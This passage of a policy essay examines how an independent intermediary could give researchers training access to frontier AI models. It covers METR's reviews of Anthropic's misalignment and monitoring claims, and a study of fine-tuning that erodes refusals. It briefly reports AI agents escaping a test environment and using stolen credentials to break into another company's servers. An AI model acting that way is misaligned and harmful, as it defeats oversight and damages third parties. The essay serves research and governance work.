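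Harrington and Vermeulen went further than Longpre and colleagues because they doubted that voluntary access would last. They considered an earlier proposal for a review board that would recommend projects to developers, who would still make the final decision. They also considered an industry-funded body and cited the one in Europe that social media companies had promised to fund before dropping the promise. They thought a law might be necessary, given the British institute's difficulties. Their model was Article 40(4) of the DSA, with a regulator issuing orders and independent experts judging the science.

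They suggested the National Science Foundation, the EU's AI Office or the British institute as possible homes, since few people have the necessary expertise and these bodies already employ some of them. But they warned against relying on one organisation for all outside research, because it would become a bottleneck. They also wanted some researchers to have continuing access, so they could monitor a model over time without applying for each project.

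Bucknall and Trager worried that leading companies cooperating through a central organisation might break competition law, or strengthen their own position and make it harder for smaller developers to enter the field. A body that only decided on access would carry less of these risks than one that also hosted joint research among the companies.

The proposals of 2023 and 2024 had some influence, but nobody appears to have set up the bodies they describe. OpenAI extended its legal protections to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft by Longpre and colleagues, who found the wording of the protections ambiguous. Two years later, Hurel and colleagues still recommended such protections for good-faith research. They described decisions about access as ad hoc and found no shared international standard for giving third parties access to frontier models.

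### Making access secure

Hurel and colleagues developed their framework through three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The framework has three levels of access, taken from earlier research. At the first level, evaluators can only query the model. At the second, they get partial access to its workings and can fine-tune it on their own data. At the third, they get the full weights, the training data and the company's internal documents.

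The framework also rates how much each kind of access could help a thief or saboteur. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest, because an attacker could tamper with how the model behaves. This category includes both full control over the weights and fine-tuning, but a company can offer fine-tuning through its own system without revealing the weights, and it can keep the altered copy away from its customers. A company that relied only on the overall rating could therefore overestimate the risk of fine-tuning, which many researchers want.

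The recommended precautions are more targeted. For fine-tuning, the company would provide a sandbox, a computer system that the model can't reach outside. Other measures include checking an evaluator's security before she begins, recording her sessions, making her login expire automatically and requiring her to destroy data afterwards. The company would handle the technical controls and share responsibility with the evaluator for most of the procedures and contract terms.

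These measures address fears that companies often cite when refusing access, so they would be useful to any future intermediary. However, the framework assumes that a company has already decided to let someone in, and it has no procedure for applicants the company rejects. It deliberately leaves open how much access is sufficient, and it excludes testing by government regulators. Google's support makes these omissions worth noting, though a group asked to study security could reasonably have left the choice of researchers to others.

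### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, through its work in the autumn of 2026, is the nearest thing to an independent body with deep access to a frontier company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out eight claims about whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another rests partly on Anthropic's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes", which are roughly deliberate attempts to make training go wrong.

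In October, three METR researchers assessed this part of the argument from the company's internal version (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also suspected, from examples the company had withheld from the public, that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

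A reader of the public report could not have reached that last finding, which shows why it helps to have an outsider read the confidential material. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's document and called their review relatively lightweight. They could read about the training experiments, but without training access they could not repeat them with different data or a different design.

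Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording and improved a method after the company commented, but did not change its conclusions. In March, METR (2026) similarly reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble a later draft METR had seen.

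In November METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared its private report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

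Anthropic could redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had occurred and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

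Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. However, METR saw much more in November than in October but could show readers less of the evidence that had persuaded it. Social Science One's confidential commission had accepted a similar arrangement with Facebook. In both cases, the public has to trust the people who saw the evidence.

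Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of an employee. He compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges, a blogger who writes about AI, does not think METR has earned that much trust, objecting that it is too small and has too many personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

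METR's published reviews partly answer one of Gyges's objections, because METR's staff criticised Anthropic's evidence and monitoring while the company could still have stopped publication. They do not answer the other objection, that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is therefore misleading, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

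METR also does a different job from the intermediary bodies that Longpre and colleagues or Harrington and Vermeulen had in mind. Its own staff assess a company's models and safety practices. METR cannot give an academic permission to retrain Claude to test an idea, because Anthropic gave METR access for its own work and no power to admit other people. METR's experience is more relevant to checking a company's claims, which Social Science One largely failed to do for Facebook's data.

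### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

An evaluator inside a company relies on employees willing to explain what they know. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

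ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, but it did not specify what they had done. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about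 the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. But a company that wanted to limit what an evaluator learned could also describe almost any frank conversation as a leak. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its secrets, and it may have legal reasons for not discussing individual employees. But by withholding the details, it left its remaining staff with little idea of what they were allowed to tell evaluators.

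That uncertainty could make METR's work harder even if the dismissals were justified. Michael Wagner had heard that Meta's researchers seldom volunteered information, and employees who fear for their jobs have a stronger reason to hold back. The three researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Those monitors would need to know which employees may speak to them, what those employees may share, and who settles disputes if the company objects.

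## How an intermediary for training access to frontier models would work

No independent body has yet arranged for outside researchers to train a frontier model, so any account of how such a body would work has to extrapolate from the social media cases, the services AI companies already sell, and published proposals.

The biggest difference from sharing data is that researchers need to use the model itself rather than a dataset the company can hand over. Their work also produces a new version of the model. The weights have to stay with the company or go to a secure facility, and somebody has to pay for the computing time. Privacy matters less than it does for social media records, because the main danger is what the trained model can do.

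The last column of the table is a judgement, since nobody has tested any of these jobs on training access.

| Job | For social media data | For training access | Does the earlier experience carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing researchers | Affiliation, independence, data protection | The same, plus computer security and sometimes nationality | Mostly |
| Reviewing proposals | Whose private life could the study reveal? | What could the trained model do, and could anyone take it away? | The procedure does, but reviewers need different expertise |
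| Hosting | Store a copy of the data | Protect the weights and run the model | Only partly |
| Checking | Are the data complete and accurate? | Did the team get the stated model, with the stated filters? | The need does, but the methods are new |
| Settling disputes | Missing data, short access, contract terms | Failed runs, swapped models, claims that a result is secret or dangerous | Mostly |
| Paying | Staff, reviews and research | All of these, plus computing time | Only partly |

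### An experiment that already exists for open models

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a closed model still refuses dangerous requests after training on harmless examples. Cao, Lyu and colleagues did this experiment on eight models with published weights (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They trained 138 versions on general instructions, programming tasks, school maths problems or medical exam questions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

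The kind of harmless data used for training made a large difference. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, originally complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. After a short round of training on general instructions or programming, it complied with 34 to 59 percent, and would explain how to plan a bank robbery. After the same amount of training on maths or medicine, it complied with no more than 1.4 percent.

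A model that complies with more harmful requests after training may no longer recognise that they are harmful, or it may recognise this and answer anyway. The compliance rate alone cannot distinguish the two, so Cao and colleagues built a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal calculations (its activations) to score how harmful a request appears. They fitted the probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the trained versions. At the end of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the gap between the two had shrunk, most of all in the versions that complied most.

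The team would like to repeat this on a closed model. It plans to train the model three times on each of five sets of examples, because Cao and colleagues found that repeats of the same training could differ by as much as 26 percentage points. If the 15 trained versions and the original each answer 288 harmful requests, as in the earlier study, the team will have 4,608 answers to assess.

### Vetting the team

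The intermediary would first check the team's affiliation, funding and competence, much as EDMO's proposed body would have. The team's links to a rival AI company would matter more than they did for Facebook data. As Bucknall and Trager point out, a developer can cheaply improve a weak model by training it on a stronger model's answers, so even ordinary queries to a model can give away some of a company's advantage.

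The intermediary would also check the security of the team's computers and logins. It could approve a whole university at once and renew the approval perhaps every two years, so that it only had to check new people and projects in between. The checks should be proportionate, since this team needs to train and query a model but doesn't need a copy of it.

### What the reviewers would judge

Reviewers of social media research ask whose data a study uses and how the study could harm those people. These questions hardly apply when the training examples are public maths problems. Reviewers of training access would instead need to judge what the trained model might be able to do, who could use it and what could leave the system.

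Reviewers could not tell whether training data would make a model less safe just by reading the examples. Training on ordinary instructions can remove much of a model's reluctance to help with crimes, even when none of the examples mention crime. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring individual examples by tracking how training moves a model's weights in dangerous directions. This could help reviewers, but for a closed model the company would probably have to calculate the scores, because it has the weights.

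A trial run would be more practical. Cao and colleagues found that much of the damage appeared early. In a typical run that weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by 22 points in total, and 9 of those came in the first eighth of the training. The intermediary could approve one short run and review the result before deciding on the other 14 runs. This would also ease the "chicken and egg" problem of choosing safeguards before anyone knows the risks.

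Reviewers would need to consider training and inspection separately. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to read a model's internals as a high risk for theft. They rate the ability to change those internals as a medium risk for theft but a high risk for disabling safeguards. This team needs to read the internals because it wants to know why refusals weaken, which it could not learn by only measuring refusals.

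### The contract and the certificate

If an AI intermediary signed one contract with each company and another with each university, it could avoid some of the contract problems that kept the researchers in EDMO's pilot from getting TikTok's data. These contracts would have to settle who is liable if someone steals or misuses the trained model.

Hurel and colleagues suggest several terms, including a deadline, set in hours, for reporting dangerous abilities and a strict ban on logging the model's answers in order to copy it. The ban needs careful wording because this team has to keep thousands of answers for its study. Limiting how many answers the team may keep and how it may use them would be safer than a general ban that the company could later apply to ordinary research records.

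Before it signs, the team needs to know what it will receive. Social media researchers rely on a codebook for this. Its counterpart here would be a certificate, which the company signs and the intermediary checks, stating:

- the exact version of the model, and whether it is the one the public uses;
- what safety training it has had;
- any filters on training examples, questions or answers;
- how the training service works, including any safety examples the company adds;
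- any changes the company makes during the study.

An undisclosed filter could ruin the experiment. Suppose the trained model complies with 40 percent of harmful requests, but a filter blocks three-quarters of those answers. The team would measure 10 percent compliance and wrongly conclude that most of the safety training had survived.

Research methods can depend on even minor model settings. Cao and colleagues made their models always choose the most likely next word, so that a repeated question gets the same answer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* notes that in October 2026 the company removed from its API the settings that control how randomly a model chooses words. A team using Claude through the ordinary service could not reproduce that part of the method, so its contract would need to provide for it.

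The intermediary's staff could check the certificate by watching the company compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at the start and end of the study. The fingerprint changes if even one weight changes, so it would expose a swapped model. It would not reveal a filter outside the model, so staff would also need to inspect the surrounding system or send the same test questions through the research and public versions. Social Science One promised this kind of routine work for Facebook's data but had nobody to do it.

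### Training and inspecting the model

If the company runs the training jobs, the team sends it the examples and settings and gets access to query each trained version. EDMO's objections to a similar system for social media data are weaker here, because the team chooses its own training data and can rehearse the experiment on an open model. Cao and colleagues published their code, test requests and probes. Bucknall and Trager also describe a proposal in which outsiders write code for a mock version of a system and the company then runs that code on the real system.

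Some runs will still fail, so the intermediary should allow for more than the planned 15 runs. It should also require the company to report every failed run and its cause. Otherwise, neither the team nor its readers could tell whether the company had left out an inconvenient result.

Inspection is harder to arrange. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can work out its weights at least approximately. To avoid this, the company or host could apply the probe inside its own system and give the team only the scores. Unless the intermediary's staff could check the code and watch it run, the team would depend on someone else's calculation, as the academics in Meta's 2020 election study did.

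Michigan's staff check results for anything that might identify a person. Here they would check the model's answers for working instructions for weapons or cyberattacks. Cao and colleagues cut answers off at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which is usually enough to show whether a model has complied but leaves less room for dangerous instructions.

### Publication and deletion

The company could fairly ask to see the paper before publication, because the paper might contain a trade secret or describe a weakness that criminals could exploit before the company had fixed it. The company would have 30 days to object, and the intermediary would decide any dispute. Otherwise, the company could hold back almost any embarrassing result by calling it a security problem.

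Bucknall and Trager accept that researchers who receive sensitive details about a model may still be unable to publish results that rely on them. Researchers should know this when they apply for access, and their paper should state whether its conclusions depend on anything they had to leave out.

After publication, the company or host would normally delete the 15 trained versions, since a version that complies with harmful requests is dangerous to keep. But deletion prevents other researchers from checking the result. The intermediary could keep the examples, settings and scores, which would let another team repeat the training as long as the original model exists. For disputed findings, keeping a sealed copy of the trained versions for a year or two would be better.

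### Three possible designs

The intermediary could limit itself to reviewing, or it could also host the model and pay for the computing. Each added role makes researchers less dependent on the company but raises the intermediary's costs.

| | Review only | Review and hosting | Review, hosting and funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model | The company | The intermediary's secure facility | The intermediary's secure facility |
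| Who holds the original weights | The company | The company and the facility | The company and the facility |
| Who pays for computing | The company or the team | The team, from grants | The intermediary |
| How the company can say no | Refuse a project, withdraw the model or end the service | Refuse to deposit the weights or later models | Refuse to deposit the weights or later models |
| How the intermediary can say no | Reject the project | Reject it, or stop results from leaving the facility | The same, or decline to fund it |
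| How governments can say no | Restrict access to the model | Also block the transfer of the weights | Also cut any public funding |

A review-only intermediary would be the easiest to start, because the weights would not move and the company could use its existing systems. But the company would see the team's plans in advance, run the experiment and supply the evidence that it had done so properly. The certificate therefore matters most in this design. A company could still delay a project by saying it had no computing power to spare, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove.

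A hosting intermediary would hold its own copy of the weights, as Michigan holds the data from the 2020 election study. The company could not quietly change the model halfway through a study, and the team could inspect it without asking the company to run each calculation. But using the weights would be much harder than storing them, because the facility would need powerful computers, the company's software and engineers who could operate both. The facility would also be an obvious target for thieves, so companies would probably refuse to deposit their newest models, though they might be more willing to deposit retired ones.

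The intermediary could help universities that cannot afford the computing by paying for it. Bucknall and Trager list computing costs among a company's reasons to refuse research access, and a company could charge a high price instead of refusing openly. *Model access for third-parties* is optimistic that philanthropists could cover rising costs if companies charged no markup. Funding research would also give the intermediary another kind of power, because it would have to choose between good projects when money ran short. Training for the 15-version study costs about three times as much as for a five-version study, but researchers using only five versions might mistake a chance result for a real effect.

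### Washington's veto

A company and an intermediary might need a government's permission even if they agreed on everything. The Center for American Progress quotes a US executive order of 2 June 2026 that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

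The order covered foreigners living in the United States, as Just Security noted, and Anthropic's foreign employees. An Indian doctoral student on the university team, for example, would have lost access even at an American university. The EU had secured an offer of access to Mythos earlier that month after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

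On 26 June, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press reports that the permission covered named organisations and their foreign employees. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on Anthropic at the end of June, and Bove (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

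The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a similar order could stop a training run or prevent half a team from inspecting the result. According to Rozenshtein, the government acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government considered the weakness grave, while Anthropic called it narrow and said other public models had the same problems. The university team would be deliberately looking for training that weakens safeguards, so an official might see a successful result as another reason to restrict the model.

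Rozenshtein considers model weights the clearest fit for US export law and doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. A hosting facility in Europe would therefore face more legal risk than a review-only body whose researchers log in to the company's system. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so a hosting facility in the US might have to exclude some of its staff. A review-only body would still face some risk, because Anthropic understood the June order to cover every kind of access.

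The government can also delay access without banning it. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that the voluntary framework gives officials up to 30 days with a new model before the company shares it with trusted partners. If the intermediary arranged access before release, researchers might have to wait for that review. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) reports that in October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered.

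An intermediary could ask the government to approve its researchers in advance, much as the Commerce Department approved named organisations in June. This would make sudden interruptions less likely, but officials would then also vet researchers, and might exclude some for their politics or nationality. The intermediary should at least publish how many researchers the government has blocked and, where the law allows, why.

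### Finding 300 reviews a year

An intermediary that received 100 applications a year and wanted three reviews of each would need 300 reviews. At the acceptance rate in EDMO's pilot, it would have to send more than 600 invitations to get them. If only 40 percent of people agreed, it would have to send 750, and to avoid asking anyone more than twice a year, it would need a list of at least 375 suitable people.

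Finding independent reviewers could be difficult, because the people who best understand how to train frontier models often work for the companies that make them. Others receive research money from those companies or hope to work there. The reviewers in EDMO's pilot needed a lot of guidance, and reviewers for a frontier model intermediary would have to judge computer security and dangerous abilities as well as scientific method.

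Accredited universities could take on some of the work, as EDMO had planned. Suppose they submit 60 of the 100 applications and review the ethics and methods themselves, while the intermediary still reviews security and misuse. The intermediary then needs one review for each of those 60 applications and three for each of the other 40. That makes 180 reviews, which require 450 invitations. If it also repeats both university reviews for one in ten of the universities' applications, it needs 12 more reviews and 30 more invitations.

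Accreditation would shift much of the work to the universities, which would still have to find people for the 120 reviews they took over. It also favours large universities with suitable staff. A paid panel might help more, because fifty people who each did six reviews a year could handle all 300 and would get better with practice. The intermediary would have to replace some of them regularly, because a small permanent panel could impose its own preferences on the whole field.

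### Would it make theft or misuse more likely?

More users mean more logins to steal and more ways into a company's systems. Hurel and colleagues write that in 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without properly restricting what they could do with it, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Even an intermediary that vetted researchers perfectly could repeat that mistake if it let them download a model.

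This objection is strong against hosting weights in an ordinary university computer centre but weaker against a review-only body, since the team would never hold the weights and could train only inside a sealed system. The added danger also depends on what criminals can already get. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a cybercrime tool whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on malware data. An outsider's contained experiment adds little to that threat unless the closed model can do something open models cannot. The most capable models may be able to, so reviewers should be stricter with those.

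Companies would also have to maintain the sealed system. Bucknall and Trager suggest that research access might need a separate service, because the extra security could slow down the commercial one. A company is unlikely to build one for three or four academic projects a year, but it would have more reason to if an intermediary brought together dozens of projects.

### Dependence on the company

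A review-only intermediary can work only as long as the company keeps offering training. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. It plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trained one of them on the last permitted day would have about a week to study the result.

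OpenAI presumably made this decision for commercial reasons, without safety researchers in mind. The decision would have the same effect on the university team as a refusal, and an intermediary without a contract could do nothing about it. The intermediary should therefore obtain multi-year commitments to a minimum number of projects, a reserve of computing time and continued access for studies already under way. Companies might accept such terms to earn public trust or to avoid a stricter law. If they didn't, only a legal duty could guarantee access, and the EU's rules on researcher access were not written for training access.

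The need to keep companies cooperating could also make the intermediary timid. It might reject a project likely to embarrass a company, or accept a company's doubtful claim that a result was secret. Social Science One faced similar pressure because it depended on Facebook. The pressure would be greatest if one or two companies funded the intermediary or supplied most of its models.

Limiting each company's share of the funding and appointing trustees who had not recently worked for one would help keep the intermediary independent. The intermediary could also publish every approved project and every refusal by a company, with the stated reason. If a company regularly refused studies of its models' safety training but accepted studies of their usefulness, outsiders could see the pattern even when each refusal looked reasonable.

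### Slow reviews and short-lived models

Social media records from 2020 remain useful for studying the 2020 election, but AI companies replace their models quickly. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its name, and promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The company acknowledges that researchers can no longer use retired models for "ongoing and comparative studies".

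Suppose a model is available for one year, and the team takes four weeks after its release to write a proposal. The intermediary then takes 16 weeks to decide, the normal limit for coordinators under the EU's rules. If the contract takes another six weeks and the experiment eight, the team has results after 34 weeks and still has time to follow them up. But a contested application under the EU rules could take 33 weeks. The team would then finish in week 51, just before the model is withdrawn.

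Even the faster schedule might produce results about a model that most people no longer used. Anthropic released two newer versions of Fable within six months of Fable 5. An intermediary would therefore need to move much faster than the European regulators have. It could vet teams before they had a project, use one standard contract and approve study designs that teams could repeat on each new model. Repeat studies might then need only a short security check.

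Old models could also remain available for research. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes eventually to make past models available again. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. Neither policy guarantees researchers access, but companies can evidently preserve old models or keep them running. Researchers could use a retired model to learn whether a problem has become better or worse from one generation to the next, though not whether the current model is safe.

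### Could researchers just use open models?

Researchers could use open-weight models for many studies. Cao and colleagues trained 138 models without asking any company to approve their proposal, and they could inspect every internal calculation. Other researchers can repeat the work years later. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, so it can't withdraw the models.

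The same study shows why open models are an imperfect substitute. Training on school maths problems weakened refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 percentage points. No other model's refusals weakened as much. Gemma-3-12B kept its refusals in 11 of 15 versions, while OLMo kept them in only 5. If open models differ this much, nobody can safely predict how a closed model with different, partly secret safety training will respond. Cao and colleagues limit their claims to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest closed models are probably much larger.

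An intermediary could therefore ask applicants to try an open model first, or to explain why that would not answer their question. Under EU rules, researchers already have to justify requesting data that are available elsewhere. The university team could use open models to test its code, drop training sets that had no effect and estimate how many repeats it needed. It might then ask for six runs on the closed model instead of 15.

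The team would still need the closed model to answer some questions. If a company claimed that its safety training survived customers' fine-tuning, results from Llama or Gemma could give the team reasons to doubt the claim, but the team could test it only by training the company's own model.
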